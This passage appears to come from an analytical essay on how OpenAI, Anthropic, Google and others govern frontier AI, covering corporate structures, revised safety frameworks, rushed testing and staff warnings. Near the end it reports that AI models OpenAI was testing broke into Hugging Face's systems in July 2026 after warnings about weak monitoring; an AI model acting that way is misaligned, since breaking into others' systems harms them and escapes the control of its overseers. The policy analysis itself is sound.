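Suppose investors had put in 10 and their returns were capped at 100 times that, or 1,000. If the company had 500 to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would receive 130 under the new ones. If it had 5,000, the nonprofit would have received 4,000 under the old rules and would receive 1,300 under the new ones. The nonprofit's share is the same under both rules when the company distributes about 1,350. These figures are invented and OpenAI's real caps were more complicated, but they show how the nonprofit gained in modest outcomes and gave up most of its claim in the extreme one,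 where AI produces enormous wealth, which is the outcome the founders had designed the cap for.

Mowshowitz argued before the deal that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI responded that the foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value passes a certain milestone. The warrant narrows the gap, but outsiders can't fully assess the terms that determine by how much.

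OpenAI changed its stated mission in the same period. In its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the next return, it dropped "safely" and the words about financial return, and wrote only that it aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity.

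The removal of "safely", which drew most of the attention, is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The new wording follows OpenAI's 2018 charter, and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not a summary in a tax return, defines the company's legal mission. That mission remains in force, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes it as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The tax return also no longer says that OpenAI is unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. That deletion was accurate, because a company that expects to burn $45 billion in a year is constrained by that need.

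### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He argued that they had taken money for a charity and used it to build a business. Musk owns a competitor and stands to gain from the suit, but that does not make his claim wrong.

Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Altman and his colleagues kept their founding promises, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price for what it gave up. The attorneys general did not settle these questions either. They agreed not to object to a transaction on certain conditions, and California expressly relied on information that OpenAI had supplied. On the scale of evidence used here, the charge that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose is still "alleged".

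The case suggests that it is hard for a private person to enforce a nonprofit's mission. A co-founder with almost unlimited money for lawyers could not get a ruling on the substance, so an ordinary donor has little chance of getting one.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit above it. The trust's five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A special share lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the number of directors the trustees could elect rose gradually. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

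Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who held seats in October, when a fifth seat was empty: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made his name in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, and this seems right. Such people may be excellent judges of whether a chief executive is honest, but it is less clear that they could tell a model was too dangerous to release if the engineers who built it advised releasing it.

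The trust has also not always had the board majority it is entitled to appoint. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie. The trustees could have secured a majority at any time by naming a fourth director.

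The founders control most of what the trust doesn't. Before the offering, Anthropic created a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and gave it to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Judging from Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, far less than their share of the vote. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the special share's votes split the same way as the public's. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups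 elected in different years, which makes a takeover slower.

The trust also exempts Anthropic from some rules for listed companies. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

### Who can stop a release, and who can end the trust

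Commentators differ on whether Anthropic's prospectus settles who can block a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees themselves have no such power. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop the company's decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. The trustees can replace four directors, and the new majority can overrule or dismiss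 the chief executive. This threat is powerful but slow, and carrying it out can backfire. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The terms for abolishing the trust are harder to determine because the trust agreement is not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation in force before the offering, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic has given employees other than the founders a separate class of share that lets them vote on a few matters but carries no financial rights.

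If Mowshowitz is right, the staff would decide whether the trust survives a conflict with the founders. This may be a better safeguard than it looks, because many of them joined for the mission and they know more about the models than any trustee. But they also own ordinary shares, whose value would fall if the company held back a profitable product. The one time the staff of a leading AI company had to choose between the board and the chief executive, nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

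### The share offering and its critics

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares.

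Public investors hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and the prospectus warns them that they will usually be unable to affect an outcome, "regardless of how they vote". In one respect this strengthens the company's promises, because shareholders can't elect a new board if Anthropic angers them by delaying a product. It also weakens any claim by management that outside investors forced it to cut corners, since those investors can't remove it.

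The remaining pressure comes through the share price. If it falls, staff who are paid partly in shares may leave, and raising the next large sum of capital becomes more expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Other experts told the agency that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who discussed the prospectus with Frazier in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), has doubted since the OpenAI crisis that inventive governance alone can contain the profit motive.

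These doubts are about how the legal structures would work under pressure. Anthropic passed one test of this kind when it refused the government's terms and risked losing customers. But at the time its founders agreed with the mission and investors were eager to invest, and the trust is not yet known to have opposed the founders.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a much angrier criticism, appeared on the day Anthropic set its price. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced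 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a wider break between Anthropic and the safety movement it grew out of.

The list of signatories is impressive but odd. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that it includes Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the race to superintelligence, also signed, as did some people who run AI companies of their own. People who disagree this much about what Anthropic should do instead can't all be objecting to the same thing, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Each charge has to be judged on its own evidence. Anthropic comes close to admitting the first, since it says openly that the technology is dangerous and that it intends to stay at the frontier.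 The charge about pledges has some basis, because Anthropic revised its safety framework.

Dario Amodei has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that a company that stops competing loses its influence over how others build AI. Less than two weeks after the statement, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Neither reply addresses the signatories' complaint about power. Under the structure Anthropic chose, much depends on seven people, and the main check on them is a trust whose first members they helped select. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

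### Companies that rely on their founders alone

xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, but state records show that it had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, and no trust, foundation or regulator had the power to object. It now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary corporation in which Musk holds most of the votes.

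Meta and Alphabet have never been PBCs. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have slightly more than half at Alphabet in the same way. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founders with this much control can choose to turn down profit, but nobody can force them to. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, but the Associated Press observes that the motto was not legally binding. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its directors answer to ordinary shareholders.

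| Company | Who elects the directors | What directors must weigh | Who can sue over the mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The foundation's board | Three interests in general, only the mission on safety | Two attorneys general, and shareholders with 2% |
| Anthropic | The trust (four) and mainly the founders (three) | Shareholders, people affected and the mission | Shareholders with $2 million in stock |
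| Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | Mainly the founders | The company and its shareholders | Nobody |
| Microsoft | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Nobody |

### What the PBC form permits and what it compels

A PBC's directors can refuse a profitable contract, hold back a product or reject a takeover bid for the sake of the mission, and can say so openly without risking the kind of ruling that went against Craigslist. This protection is useful to a company whose leaders want to keep their promises. It makes the Anthropic board's position in the dispute with the government much safer than an ordinary board's would have been.

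The form compels much less. Directors must consider the public, but they can still launch a harmful product. Suppose a PBC's board hears that a new chatbot will probably harm some teenagers, weighs this against the revenue and the benefits to other users, records its reasons and approves the launch. A court would be unlikely to intervene unless no sensible person could have made that decision. The duty to report is just as weak, since the company can choose how to measure its own success unless its charter sets the measures.

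Shareholders have the right to enforce even these duties, but they have little reason to use it when a company breaks a promise in order to earn more, because they benefit too, at least for a while. They might sue if the broken promise later cost them money, or if false statements about safety had misled them when they bought shares, but the second kind of claim comes from securities law and is open to shareholders of any listed company. OpenAI is the exception, because two elected officials can act for the public there, though they have other duties and limited staff, and they see mostly what OpenAI shows them. At Anthropic, the trustees can choose to act through the directors they appoint. A person harmed by either company's product has to bring an ordinary injury claim, as they would against a company that had made no promises.

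## Published safety and ethics rules, and how they were changed

Managers at an AI company, rather than its directors, usually make the decisions about individual models and customers. They work from the company's own published rules, mainly its safety framework and its principles on acceptable uses. Since the start of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each rewritten a rule that could have lost them business.

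### How a safety framework works

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the company dealt with each danger in four steps. For weapons of mass destruction, they were:

1. A capability threshold. A model crossed it if it could significantly help someone with a basic science education to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
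2. A test. Anthropic would examine a model in full if it was much more capable than the last one examined, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. If staff could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, they would treat it as having crossed.
3. A required safeguard, called the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had to block persistent attempts at misuse, and to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
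4. A promise to stop. If neither the safeguard nor an equivalent stopgap was ready, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

The second step puts the burden of proof on the company. This mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was below the threshold. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the evidence was still unclear nine months later. Karnofsky, who led the later revision of the policy, credits the old version with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with such weapons. Many busy teams had to cooperate on that work, and the published requirement gave them a reason to.

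The same month also showed that a company can weaken its rules before it has to meet them. On 14 May, eight days before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered employees with privileged access to the weights. In the change log, Anthropic explained that someone seeking a weapon is more likely to trick the model than to steal it. That is reasonable, but Karnofsky also calls protection against employees with such access unrealistic in the time the company had, so the deadline probably mattered too.

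### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. The company can therefore weigh the cost of keeping a promise against the damage to its reputation from rewriting it. Rewriting does some damage whenever it happens, while the cost of keeping the promise grows with the business. Withdrawing all its models for a quarter would have cost Anthropic $1.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. A real pause would cost less, because customers could keep using older models, but that cost would grow in the same way.

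A company's record of keeping its safety promises is weak evidence that it will keep the next one, because later promises can be much harder to keep. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. The next levels would probably have required it to keep out the spy agencies of major powers. RAND, an American research institute, designed its top security standard for attackers of that kind and has judged that no company can yet meet it.

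When declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would hurt the company, the people testing it are also under pressure to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that declaring that a model had crossed one could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable calls. His remark supports the revision he wanted, but it is still a damaging admission from a senior employee.

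### Three rules, before and after

OpenAI set out its original rule in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and replaced it in April 2025 with the framework's second version. Anthropic's new wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Google published its principles in 2018 and replaced them in February 2025.

| Company | Old wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
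| Anthropic | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | On its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | If a rival releases a risky system: "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
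| Google | No weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | Oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

An outsider might have been able to tell if a company broke any of the old rules, but the new rules leave much more to the company's own judgment.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

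The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept the ASL-3 protections as Anthropic's own commitment but made security against state attackers a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with commitments to publish a list of safety goals, grade itself on them, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

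Anthropic also raised a threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of one entry-level researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, the equivalent threshold was a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself had plausibly caused. Anthropic says the onset of runaway self-improvement has proved hard to define. That is probably true, but a model would now have to be far more capable before the rule applied.

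Some of the later changes tightened the policy. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider pausing" when no rule requires it, but this only states an attitude, so nobody could hold the company to it.

The old promise had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces this exception to 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

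Anthropic said it made the change because its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could meet the highest standards alone. Its main reason was that a careful company that paused would fall behind careless ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did not mention profit among these reasons. But Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, says he sought the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A week before the revision, Amodei said in the interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic's safety work made the commercial pressure on it "even harder". These statements are good evidence that commercial cost was one consideration, but not that it was the deciding one.

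Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to agree with it. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly, and that dropping it openly was the most honest option. This is right if Anthropic was never going to pause, but the company could still have made other promises. For example, Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending on safety, which Anthropic could promise whatever its rivals did.

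### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. The company must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

The reasoning behind it is partly sound. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from another company's chatbot, ChatGPT prevents less harm by refusing to give them. But refusing still prevents some harm if ChatGPT would explain the steps better or reach many more people.

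The last condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. A third company that had the same clause and also started at 8 could then do the same. Both companies would have halved their safeguards in response to one careless rival, and each could say that its own step had added little to the danger. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

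Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from the framework. In 2023, OpenAI had listed persuasion among the dangers that could block a launch, because a sufficiently persuasive model might sway elections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political campaigning.

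AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better organised and welcomes its attention to models that might act against their makers' wishes inside the company, but finds it too vague to be much of a commitment. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the text demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That seems too strong if it means the text makes no demands, since the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before OpenAI launches a highly capable model. But OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, so outsiders can't count on any particular safeguard.

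### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its pledge under pressure from thousands of its staff, who had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles*, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas. That October the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge seems to have helped cost Google a chance at the contract.

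In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the new approach in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

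This is a reasonable argument for supplying a democratic country's army, but it does not explain why Google also dropped its limits on surveillance, or why a narrower exception would not have been enough. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic won its contract while refusing to support fully autonomous weapons. The order of events also does not establish that Google had a commercial motive. Google's contract was worth less than 0.2% of Alphabet's recent quarterly revenue, though defence work as a whole could bring in much more. Google did clearly give up a rule that outsiders could check. Its new standard does not exclude weapons, because international law permits many of them.

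### How outsiders grade the rules

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would reach 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on the field being new.

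Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most hedged important commitments, including the decision to pause, with phrases such as "may consider". Several measured their risk against competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards everywhere. The study came out before Anthropic's February revision. It scored written commitments, so a company that behaves better than its documents promise would get no credit.

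The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers conduct as well. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. On the index's scale, an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. Microsoft was not among the nine, but the other five companies discussed here were:

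| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |

"Existential safety" means preventing AI from escaping human control. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and several of its reviewers share its fears, so another panel might have graded more generously. xAI did not answer the survey, which may have lowered its score. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, and anyone can confirm it for Anthropic by comparing the two versions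 of its policy.

Vague wording matters more now that breaking a framework can be illegal. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. At its recent rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out how the company meets the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union. Having separate documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the one that is easier to change.

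### Would a lone pause help careless rivals?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company holds back, others will take the lead. OpenAI's clause and Google's appeal to global competition are similar. How much care would be lost depends on which companies benefit. If a pause by Anthropic mainly helped OpenAI or Google, the lead would pass to companies that the index grades only slightly lower, but the loss would be much greater if it helped xAI. Anthropic has not shown which is more likely.

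Karnofsky thinks Anthropic might have to stop or slow down for years to become secure against state attackers, and could well be irrelevant by then. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm governments into acting, because the evidence of danger is still ambiguous and they might see the pause as a false alarm. These are good reasons not to promise an unlimited pause, but much weaker reasons not to promise a limited one, such as stopping for up to three months whenever a model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards.

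Anthropic's revised policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, and the other if all its competitors at the same level have shown that their models are safe. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. When it revised the policy, it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

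Karnofsky's view of the race makes the second promise seem even less useful. The policy describes the race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down first. Karnofsky disagrees, because he expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat anyone's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies are unlikely to produce the evidence of safety that would oblige Anthropic to match them.

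### Two decisions that cost Anthropic something

Anthropic also kept its limits in a dispute with the Pentagon (the Department of War), refusing to give up its contract's ban on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials argued that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. Amodei said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values.

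The Pentagon's argument is worth considering, because voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from another company. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure associated with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The latest ruling Nolan reports, from September, upheld the label, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

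The contract was a small sacrifice. It was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Anthropic was then taking in. Anthropic could lose far more from the label, because it could drive away companies that work for the military. Anthropic was not refusing military work in general, and had already supplied Claude for classified use.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A rival had stepped in, as the argument against pausing alone predicts, yet Anthropic had still refused. A company can refuse to take part in something wrong whatever others do, while a pause meant to make the world safer works only if others don't cancel it out. That distinction only partly justifies treating the refusal and the pause differently, because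 the old promise to pause included an undertaking that Anthropic would not itself build a catastrophically dangerous model.

The second decision came nine months after the revision. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making models more capable.

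The cost of waiting is hard to estimate. Anthropic owes about $70 billion within a year, mostly for computing, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks, but it can use much of that computing capacity to serve customers and run smaller experiments. It could also afford to wait, having just raised more than $100 billion.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and nothing obliges its rivals to wait. The estimate suggests that the delay does very little to slow the race. Amodei said the time was for making the next model more secure and better behaved. The estimate does not measure that,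 and nobody can judge it until Anthropic reports what it did with the six weeks.

In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The delay is too short to prove him wrong, and Amodei did not say the policy required it. But it shows that Anthropic can stop a major training run for six weeks while its competitors continue, which makes it harder to explain why the company could not promise even that much in advance.

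## Testing, launch dates and staff who object

An employee who thinks a model needs more testing has to persuade someone with the authority to delay it. At Anthropic, Amodei could delay the next model on his own authority. At OpenAI, staff run the tests that the safety framework requires and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group advises the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the final decision unless the foundation's safety committee intervenes. Executives also set the launch date, so the people who rule on an objection would have to explain a delay to customers and investors.

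Testing comes near the end of a project, so earlier delays tend to shorten it. Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 March, test it for six weeks and launch it in mid-April. If training takes five weeks longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week. They may still finish every planned test, but if they find a serious fault, engineers can't fix it without delaying the launch. With six weeks, the testers could have reported the same fault early enough for engineers to fix it before the launch date.

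### GPT-4o, Superalignment and the exit agreements

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case of rushed safety testing. The Washington Post reported two months later that the company had fitted the main safety tests into a single week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team thought the tests had been sufficient but badly timed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A later wrongful-death lawsuit alleges that the company brought the launch forward so that it would come a day before a Google event.

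OpenAI's haste in testing GPT-4o is well documented, but nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a reason not to launch. OpenAI could also say that it kept its 2023 pledge to the White House, since it gave more than 70 outside experts access to the model and the pledge set no minimum time for testing. A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some testers thought it felt slightly off.

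In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

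OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so this looks much more like a broken commitment than the GPT-4o tests do, although OpenAI could reply that the four years weren't over. The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing capacity grew. If capacity grew tenfold, the original 20% would be only 2% of the new total. The team also competed directly with the business for chips, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time.

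People who left in protest had a further reason to keep quiet. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. The company then released former staff from the promise. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat of losing them could still keep people silent.

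### Shorter tests, late reports and smaller teams

The pressure on testers continued after 2024. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI responded that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people find by working with a model for weeks.

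Companies have also launched models before telling the public how the tests went. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. All three companies had promised in Seoul to be open about how they handled severe risks, but outsiders can't easily dispute a company's decision to call a release "experimental" or to say it isn't "frontier". A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it does mean that customers used the model for weeks without a report to check.

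OpenAI has closed other teams since Superalignment. In October 2024 it disbanded one that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of about seven set up in September 2024 to promote the company's purpose inside and outside the firm. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. That may be true, since safety work can continue in other teams, but staff who report to a product manager have less freedom to say that a product should be delayed.

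Estimates of how many people work on safety are poor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic who had already left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 were left. His figure depends on whom he counted, and it leaves out people who filter dangerous requests, for example. OpenAI has also hired many staff since.

Researchers have also resigned from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another Anthropic researcher resigned after the summer's security incidents and warned about where the technology was heading. Resignations are weak evidence about any particular decision, because people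 leave for several reasons and satisfied employees seldom publish letters. A petition may be a better guide to opinion inside the companies. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed one calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and that is far too many people to have come only from safety teams.

### The warnings before July 2026

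In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which draws on the messages, says executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

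杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same investigation, adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. If so, a warning about testing could reach people able to act on it without ever reaching the foundation's committee. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. However, the two employees had already reached top executives, so their problem wasn't a lack of channels.

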